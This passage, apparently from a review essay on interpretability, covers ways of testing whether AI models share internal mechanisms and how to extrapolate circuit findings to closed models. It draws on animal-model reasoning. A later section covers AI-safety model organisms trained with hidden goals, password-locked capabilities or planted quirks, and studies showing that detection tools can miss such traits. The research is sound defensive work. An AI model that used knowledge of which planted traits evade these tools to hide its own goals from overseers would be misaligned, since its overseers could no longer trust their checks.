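Their procedure repeats a simple comparison. In each round, it produces a variant of model 1 and checks whether model 1 is closer to this variant than to model 2. It then does the same for model 2. Let p₁ be the share of rounds in which model 1 is closer to its own variant, and p₂ the corresponding share for model 2. The score, called congruity, is

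congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

If the models have different interpretations, each should nearly always be closer to its own variants than to the other model, so p₁ and p₂ are both close to 1 and congruity is close to 0. If the interpretations are the same, a variant of model 1 should be closer to model 1 than model 2 is only by chance, so p₁ and p₂ are both about 0.5 and congruity is about 1. If p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.8, congruity is 0.3.

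Because the formula adds the two shares together, it can give a perfect congruity of 1 to two families that look nothing alike. Suppose the variants of model 1 are all very similar and those of model 2 are widely scattered. Model 1 could always be closest to its own variants, while model 2 was always closer to model 1 than to its own. Then p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, so congruity is 1. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would avoid this problem.

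### What the theorems guarantee

Sun and Toneva also prove results that relate the distance between representations to the distance between interpretations. They define the latter, D, by comparing the two sets of implementations. For each implementation in one set, they find how far it is from the other set, and D is the largest such distance in either direction. Under their assumptions,

D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ + 2ω.

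Here κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much the implementations of each interpretation vary, and δ₁ and δ₂ measure how far each model's layers are from being a linear version of its output. Δ is an upper bound on the difference between the two models' outputs, and ω is the error in recovering the relevant parts of a circuit from the representations.

Similar representations therefore guarantee similar interpretations only if κ₁ and κ₂ are small. If both were 3, even identical representations would guarantee only that D was at most 6 plus the remaining terms. The guarantee is weakest for the vaguest interpretations, because they have many varied implementations.

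The second result is meant to work in the other direction, so that very different representations imply different interpretations:

D ≥ (d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1),

where L limits how much a small change in a circuit can change the representations. As stated, this bound has no force. A lemma in Sun and Toneva's appendix shows that, under the same assumptions, d is never greater than δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. The right-hand side is then never above zero, and a distance cannot be negative anyway. The cause is the assumption that every layer is close to a linear version of the output. If that holds, two models with similar outputs will automatically have similar representations.

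A third result implies that when the interpretations differ, a model will usually be closer to its own variants than to implementations of the other interpretation. The exceptions are when its own variants are widely scattered or when an implementation of the other interpretation happens to have similar representations. Given these limits, the main support for the method comes from its experiments.

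### Testing the method

The first experiment used networks whose algorithms Sun and Toneva had chosen. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, for example by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates, one of them by counting how many numbers in the list are smaller than each entry. For each algorithm, they produced 100 transformers with two to six layers, all at least 96% accurate.

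Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity despite their different architectures. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding algorithms. This is good evidence that the method can separate algorithms that behaviour alone would not. The intermediate score also seems right, since the sorting algorithms share their first step. But Sun and Toneva trained these networks to follow the chosen algorithms, and networks that learn without this constraint may not fall into such distinct groups.

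Sun and Toneva then tested GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters on the task about John and Mary. Earlier studies had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one across the Pythia models. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the output of heads outside the circuit with their output on a sentence with the names swapped. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. They conclude that, for this task, a researcher could study Pythia-160M instead of Pythia-2.8B.

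The scores agree with the earlier circuit studies, but all the Pythia models share their training data and basic design, so they might have similar representations for reasons unrelated to this circuit. A stronger test would include two models from one family with different circuits, or two from different families with the same circuit. Sun and Toneva also could not explain some exceptions, such as a raised score between Pythia-160M and the medium-sized GPT-2.

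A third experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next token and naming a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48 across all tokens. It was higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend more on grammar, but no higher for articles and prepositions. A score near 0.5 may therefore be a baseline in some settings, which makes the score of 0.43 between sorting algorithms harder to interpret.

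Researchers who use the method must still look inside a model to find out which parts are unimportant for the task, although this is easier than explaining the important ones. They also cannot tell from a high score what the shared algorithm is.

### Naming the level of description

Sun and Toneva also prove that equivalence means little unless researchers fix the level of description. At the coarsest level, a model is described as a single step that turns input into output, so two models that give the same outputs on a task have identical descriptions. If any level is allowed, all models with the same behaviour therefore count as having the same mechanism. At the finest level, where every weight matters, even a lightly fine-tuned model differs from its base. In Sun and Toneva's procedure, the researcher sets the level by choosing which changes to a model count as unimportant.

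Whether systems share a mechanism for induction can depend on how detailed the description is. Transformers, Mamba models and the altered one-layer transformers can all fit the description "find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next". Ordinary transformers also fit the more detailed description "record each token's predecessor in one layer, then match against that record in a later layer", but the altered ones need not, and most of the Mamba models that Arora and colleagues tested did not. The clock and the pizza are a similar case, since McCracken and colleagues regard these different procedures as versions of one more abstract algorithm.

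So the statement that two models have "the same mechanism" is incomplete unless it specifies the level at which they match. The right level depends on what the researcher wants to infer. The first description of induction is enough to predict that two models will both continue a repeated phrase. Predicting that removing a previous-token head will stop both from doing so requires the second description, along with evidence that no other head would take over.

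## Judging a system that cannot be examined directly

Ablation, stitching and swaps of internal activity all require access to a model's internals, but many companies keep the weights of their leading models private. Outsiders can only send such a model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. To argue that it contains a particular circuit, they have to find the circuit in a model they can examine and then give a reason to think the private model works the same way.

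Medical researchers have a similar problem when they want to know whether a substance causes cancer. They cannot deliberately expose people to it, so they expose rats and draw conclusions about humans. The philosopher Daniel Steel analysed such inferences in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), and Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews the book with research on language models in mind.

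### The extrapolator's circle

Inferring something about humans from rats is only worthwhile if researchers cannot settle the matter by studying humans. But the inference is only reliable if rats and humans are alike in the respects that affect the result, and establishing this seems to require the knowledge of humans that the researchers lack. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

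To show that a closed model copies names with the same kinds of attention head as an open one, a researcher would have to examine the closed model's heads. A researcher who could do that would not need to infer the mechanism from the open model.

One response, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that related systems work alike unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. A researcher reasons this way if they find a circuit in a small model and assume that a larger model from the same company has it too. Trott objects that the rule is most permissive where people know least, since someone who knows almost nothing about two systems will not know of any differences between them. The rule also gives no guidance once a difference is found. Steel also objects that related systems often differ in ways that matter, so researchers need further evidence that the relevant mechanisms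 are the same, and the need for that evidence leads back into the circle.

More elaborate methods can have the same defect. In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, Khosrowi (2019) argues that the techniques economists have proposed for applying experimental results to a new population require so much information about that population that one could work out the effect from that information alone.

### Comparative process tracing

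Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers start with the systems they can study freely and trace the stages that lead from the cause to the effect. They then identify the stages at which the target is likely to differ in a way that would change the outcome. Finally, they examine the target at those stages, using whatever limited evidence they can get, so they do not have to observe the target's whole process.

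His main example concerns aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds that grow on food crops. Scientists knew that aflatoxins cause cancer in rats, but experiments had not found that they do so in mice. They also knew that people exposed to aflatoxins have a higher risk of cancer, but this was only a correlation, and an experiment on people would have been unethical. Simple induction cannot resolve the conflict between the rat and mouse results, since rats and mice are equally closely related to humans.

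The body processes aflatoxins in two phases. The first is much the same in mice, rats and humans, although faster in mice. The second makes the toxin harmless very effectively in mice but not in rats or humans.

Researchers could follow the later stages in rats. The toxin's breakdown product binds to the DNA of liver cells at sites that contain guanine, one of DNA's four bases. These cells then develop unusually many mutations in which an adenine–thymine pair replaces a guanine–cytosine pair. The same change occurs in human cells in the laboratory. It also turned up in activated oncogenes (genes that can drive cancer) in rats given aflatoxins, but not in untreated rats.

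Rats therefore resemble humans at the stage where mice differ from both, which makes the rat the better guide. Rat cells had considerably less aflatoxin bound to their DNA than human cells did, so the size of the effect in rats may be a lower bound for humans. However, Trott points out that the rat cells were in living animals and the human cells were in the laboratory, so the setting could account for some of the difference.

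### What the unobserved stages have to be like

This method escapes the circle only if researchers can use the stages they observe to learn about those they cannot. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, a philosophical study of drug research, describes the most favourable case, in which the process has a bottleneck. Suppose a cause works through stages A, B, C and D, and everything A contributes to the outcome passes through B. If B responds to the cause in the same way in rats and humans, any difference at A does not matter, and researchers only have to compare the stages after B.

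The reasoning fails if the cause can also produce the outcome without going through B, or if C or D differs in a way nobody has checked. Researchers sometimes reason in the other direction, from a match at D to a match at B and C, which is safe only if any relevant difference at B or C would show up at D. They have to judge whether these conditions hold from what they know about other species, so the method lets them know less about the target, but they still need background knowledge.

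Outsiders can observe only the output of a closed language model. They have no equivalent of human cells in a dish. This matters because not every internal difference affects the output. The clock network and the pizza network can be distinguished by their scores but not by their answers, which is a good reason to use a closed model's probabilities wherever the company provides them.

The two kinds of inference also have different aims. Toxicologists wanted to know whether aflatoxins cause cancer in humans, so an internal difference that did not affect the answer would not have concerned them. A claim that a closed model has a certain circuit is about the internals themselves, so it requires that there are no important hidden differences. Matching outputs can show only that any hidden differences do not change the outputs for the inputs tested.

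### Specimens and shared ancestry

Levy and Currie think biologists can often rely on shared ancestry instead of comparing mechanisms stage by stage. They contrast model organisms with theoretical models, such as the equations Vito Volterra devised in the 1920s to describe predators and their prey. Volterra chose what went into his equations and applied them to the fish of the Adriatic because the fish and the equations had certain features in common. Biologists treat a fruit fly as a specimen of a wider class rather than a construction, and they extrapolate from it empirically, using evidence that the class is fairly uniform.

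One of their examples closely resembles the problem of a large closed model. The colossal squid weighs around half a ton and lives in the deep sea, and no live specimen is available for measuring its energy use. Rui Rosa and Brad Seibel estimated this in 2010 from smaller squid of the same family. The inference is that if several members of a family have a trait, their common ancestor probably had it, and if so, its other descendants probably have it too. Rosa and Seibel also needed a general rule for how metabolism changes with body size. They concluded that the colossal squid needs far less food than other top predators of the southern oceans, and suggested that it ambushes its prey instead of chasing it.

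A researcher who has found a circuit in several small models might reason about a large one in the same way. But the squid inherited their metabolism from a common ancestor, whereas a company may have trained each of its models from separate random weights. Researchers also have no established rule for how circuits change with size.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) collects several criticisms of this view. Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli object that it puts too much weight on the organism's ancestry and neglects the long work scientific communities do to turn a species into a useful model. Inference from ancestry is also harder when the organism and its target have lived in different environments. Jessica Bolker warns of "unknown unknowns", since laboratory conditions shape the animals and researchers may not know which features have to match. Laboratories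 breed out natural variation so that others can repeat their experiments, but this can make the animals less representative, so some researchers now re-expose laboratory mice to microbes.

The point about environments applies to AI. Two models that descend from one base may have had very different further training, and the public usually knows little about what a company did to a closed model. Levy and Currie also note that bacteria pass genes to unrelated bacteria, which blurs the lineages on which the inference depends. Merging and distillation can similarly make it hard to tell where a model's traits came from.

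The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses using artificial networks as model organisms for animals and humans. The networks share no evolutionary history with either, so it is unclear which creatures findings from them would apply to. This problem is much smaller when both systems are AI models and one descends from the other. It partly returns when the two models have no common trained ancestor, because we then cannot use ancestry to judge how far a finding extends.

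### Shared parts and different outcomes

Drug researchers rely on homology mainly to judge whether individual components are similar. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* explains that researchers looking for a drug target need a molecule with a similar structure and function in the animal and in humans. The rest of the mechanism can differ. Statins, for example, lower cholesterol by blocking an enzyme the body needs to make it. Yeast has two genes homologous to the human gene for this enzyme, though it uses the enzyme to make a different substance. In experiments, statins caused yeast cells to increase the activity of many genes in the same pathway, apparently to compensate, and work on human cells confirmed this.

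Predicting what a drug will do to a whole person is much harder, because a second mechanism can cancel or alter the effect of the first, a problem known as masking. The antibody TGN1412, for example, acts on a receptor found on certain immune cells. The part of the receptor outside the cell is identical in humans and the monkeys used for testing. In the first human trial, six volunteers received one five-hundredth of the dose that had been safe in monkeys, and it set off a runaway immune reaction. One explanation is that the human cells responsible for this reaction have the receptor, while the equivalent monkey cells do not.

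Masking can also hide a benefit. The first statin lowered cholesterol in dogs and monkeys but had almost no effect on it in rats, because rats' livers responded by producing more of the enzyme that the drug blocked.

Backup heads in a language model can mask the effect of removing a circuit. Someone could therefore be right that a closed model has a certain circuit but wrong about what the model would do without it.

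Testing a drug in several very different species gives some protection against misleading results, because the results are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction by coincidence. Researchers can likewise look for a circuit in open models from several companies. This helps less if the models learned from much the same text, because they may then share peculiarities.

### Model organisms in AI safety

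In AI safety, "model organism" usually means a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a trait that worries them, such as a hidden goal, so that they can study it or use it to test their tools. It is more like a mouse bred to develop a disease than an ordinary laboratory mouse.

The blog post *Three types of model organism* classifies model organisms by purpose. Worst-case organisms make a problem as hard as possible. For instance, if a safety technique can uncover a capability that researchers have locked behind a password, it should also uncover capabilities that nobody tried to hide. Natural organisms come from realistic changes to training and show how a failure could arise. Researchers train a trait directly into constructed organisms, by methods no company would use on a real product, hoping to learn how a system with that trait behaves.

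Commenters on the post dispute the boundary between worst-case and constructed organisms, since both are trained directly for the trait. Another commenter argues that an organism can show that a failure is possible but never that it won't occur, which is a reasonable limit on all three types. Even a worst-case organism supports a conclusion about real systems only if it is harder to handle than they are, and that is itself a claim about the real systems. The post suggests building constructed organisms by several independent methods and trusting the results that recur.

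### The model organism lottery

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of construction matters. They trained 61 model organisms from two small open models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, each with one of three harmless quirks: treating eight false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters.

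The researchers used seven methods to train the quirk into a model. Six added it to a finished model, using one of three kinds of material: example conversations that displayed the quirk, synthetic documents that mentioned it, or pairs of answers in which the preferred one displayed it. Training on such pairs is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each kind of material was used with and without an equal amount of unrelated text. The seventh method, which was meant to be more realistic, worked the quirk into the preference data from the model's original training and repeated that stage.

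Organisms that display a quirk more often might be easier to diagnose for that reason alone. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until organisms with the same quirk displayed it at similar rates. With a few exceptions, the rates were within six percentage points of the seventh method's rate. On average, the quirks appeared in only 0.14% of responses to unrelated prompts.

They then tried to identify the quirks with four tools that examine a model's internal activity. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity in plain English. Another was the logit lens, which shows which tokens would be most likely if a given layer were the last. The other two were a refinement of the logit lens and a method that exaggerates the differences between the organism and the original model and examines the resulting text.

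The success of these tools varied widely between organisms with the same quirk, and no ranking of the training methods held across quirks, tools and base models, but the realistic method tended to produce organisms that were hard to read. Adding unrelated text had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle, it made the quirk substantially harder to identify in two, made it easier in two and made little difference in four. Changing the order of the training data also made little difference, so chance in the ordering does not explain the results, although the researchers checked this only for the cake-baking quirk.

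They also trained 96 students on text produced by other models that had the quirks. Each student started from a different base model than its teacher, to prevent the hidden transfer of traits found in subliminal learning. The activation oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained organisms and 16.3% of the time in students of those organisms. It did so 5.6% of the time in students whose teachers had learned from preference pairs.

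This is a serious problem for generalising from model organisms to models that acquired a trait in ordinary training. A tool that works on an organism may be detecting traces of how researchers made the organism. If the tool finds nothing in a commercial model, the model may lack the trait or may have acquired it in a way that leaves fewer traces. The tools also worked best when they could compare the organism with the model it came from, but Szablewski and colleagues note that many leading models have no natural counterpart to compare with.

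The study measured how easily the tools could identify a quirk, so it does not show that the models produce the same quirk through different circuits. Two models could use the same circuit while one has more activity elsewhere that reveals the quirk. The study also used only small models with benign quirks.

Szablewski and colleagues suggested that organisms trained after the fact may be easy to read partly because their training text is unnatural in style. A follow-up, *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026), complicates this explanation. It re-examined 19 of the organisms and found that some training methods had damaged the models' general abilities. For example, two cake-baking organisms both displayed the quirk 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other kept repeating itself.

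Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens worked better on organisms that training had damaged less. Its success rose with an organism's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test (rank correlation 0.76), and with the quality of its conversation (0.61). Nineteen organisms with three quirks are too few to separate the effect of damage from that of the quirk or the training method. But the result means we cannot assume that a trait acquired in ordinary training will be harder to read than a planted one because its training was more natural. Tests on planted traits may overestimate how well some tools read ordinary traits and underestimate it for others.

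### Which causal evidence supports which claim

Even in an open model, researchers can claim more than their experiments support. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims and evidence using the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers associations, the next the effects of interventions, and the highest what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one.

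Different claims about a model's refusal of harmful requests need different evidence. If activity in some layer predicts whether the model will refuse, this association shows that information about refusal is available in that layer, but an earlier layer might be responsible for both the activity and the refusal. If researchers change the activity and the model refuses more often, they have shown that this intervention works under the conditions they tested. They have not shown that they found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against a new method of tricking the model. To claim that a different pattern of activity would have made the model refuse a particular request it granted, they need evidence about that request, and the answer may not hold for others.

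Ablating a circuit is evidence from the middle rung. It supports a claim about what that ablation does to that model on the prompts tested. Carrying the result further requires what Pearl and Elias Bareinboim call transportability, meaning that the differences between the old setting and the new one are known well enough to correct for. In a simple case, the correction is a weighted average:

effect in the new setting = Σ (effect on prompts of type z) × (share of type z in the new setting).

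Suppose ablating a circuit lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on lists of random words and by 20 points on ordinary prose. On a test with equal numbers of each, the average loss is 40 points. If a tenth of users' prompts are random lists and the rest are ordinary prose, the expected loss is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 20 = 24 points. This reweighting works for the same model with a new mixture of prompts. Applying it to a closed model would mean assuming that the same two losses hold there, which nobody outside the company that built it can check.

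Joshi and colleagues also stress that what researchers can learn about a system depends on what they can do to it. Two iron filings, one magnetised, look and weigh the same, and only something like a magnet reveals the difference. Outsiders can change a closed model's inputs, and this is a real intervention that shows what its outputs depend on. But they cannot intervene on its internals, so their evidence may leave several mechanisms equally possible.

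### A circuit claimed for a closed relative

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a small transformer and sells access to a much larger model with a similar name. Researchers study how the small model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". They find the familiar three-step circuit, in which one group of heads steers attention away from the repeated name, and claim that the larger model follows the same steps. It is sensible to compare the models by their steps, since we wouldn't expect their individual heads to correspond.

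The models' similar names are not evidence of common origin. If the company trained both from separate random weights, lineage is no evidence that they share the circuit. If it made the small model by pruning the large one, the small model probably inherited the circuit, although later training could have changed it. If it distilled the small model from the large one, the small model need not have inherited the circuit. Outsiders depend on the company's account, or on family trees inferred from the models' outputs, to find out which happened.

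Architecture gives more support. The same steps appeared in Pythia models of very different sizes, so a larger model with the same kinds of components and similar training data may well have them too. The researchers could strengthen the argument by finding the circuit in open models of intermediate size. Mechanistic Validity's *Cross-Architecture Generalization*, a checklist from a small research project, warns against claiming that a circuit generalises across architectures after testing only different sizes of one model family. That matters less here because the claim is about a larger model in the same family. The greater risk is that the company changed the design or the data without saying so.

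Altered sentences are a more useful test of behaviour than ordinary ones, because any competent model can complete the ordinary ones. A circuit that detects a repeated name might work poorly when both names have occurred twice, as in "John and Mary went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". If both models fail on the same altered sentences and favour the same wrong names, they probably share some mechanism. If the large model makes none of these errors, it may still have the circuit, with other heads that correct its output.

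The table illustrates this reasoning with invented numbers. It assumes that lineage and architecture have already made the claim three times as likely to be true as false, and each row applies Bayes' rule to one further observation. The last two rows describe an experiment that requires access to the large model. The experimenter runs the model on a sentence in which Mary is the repeated name, records the activity of the heads that steer attention, and copies that activity into a run in which John is the repeated name. If the model uses the circuit, its answer should change from "Mary" to "John".

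| Observation of the large model | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It completes ordinary sentences correctly | 0.99 | 0.95 | 3.1 to 1 in favour |
| It makes the small model's errors on altered sentences | 0.5 | 0.1 | 15 to 1 in favour |
| It does not make those errors | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 to 1 in favour |
| The swap changes its answer | 0.9 | 0.05 | 54 to 1 in favour |
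| The swap does not change its answer | 0.1 | 0.95 | 3.2 to 1 against |

Different numbers would change the odds, but the swap would remain the most informative observation as long as models without the circuit rarely pass it and models with the circuit rarely fail it. It is the only observation in the table that could turn the verdict against the claim. A failure would not be conclusive, since the experimenter might have chosen the wrong heads or other heads might have compensated.

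The company could run this experiment without publishing its weights. The researchers would specify in advance how to identify the steering heads, how often the answer should change if their hypothesis is right, and how often it would change if the experimenter swapped randomly chosen heads instead. The company, or an auditor with access to the model, would then only need to report the results.
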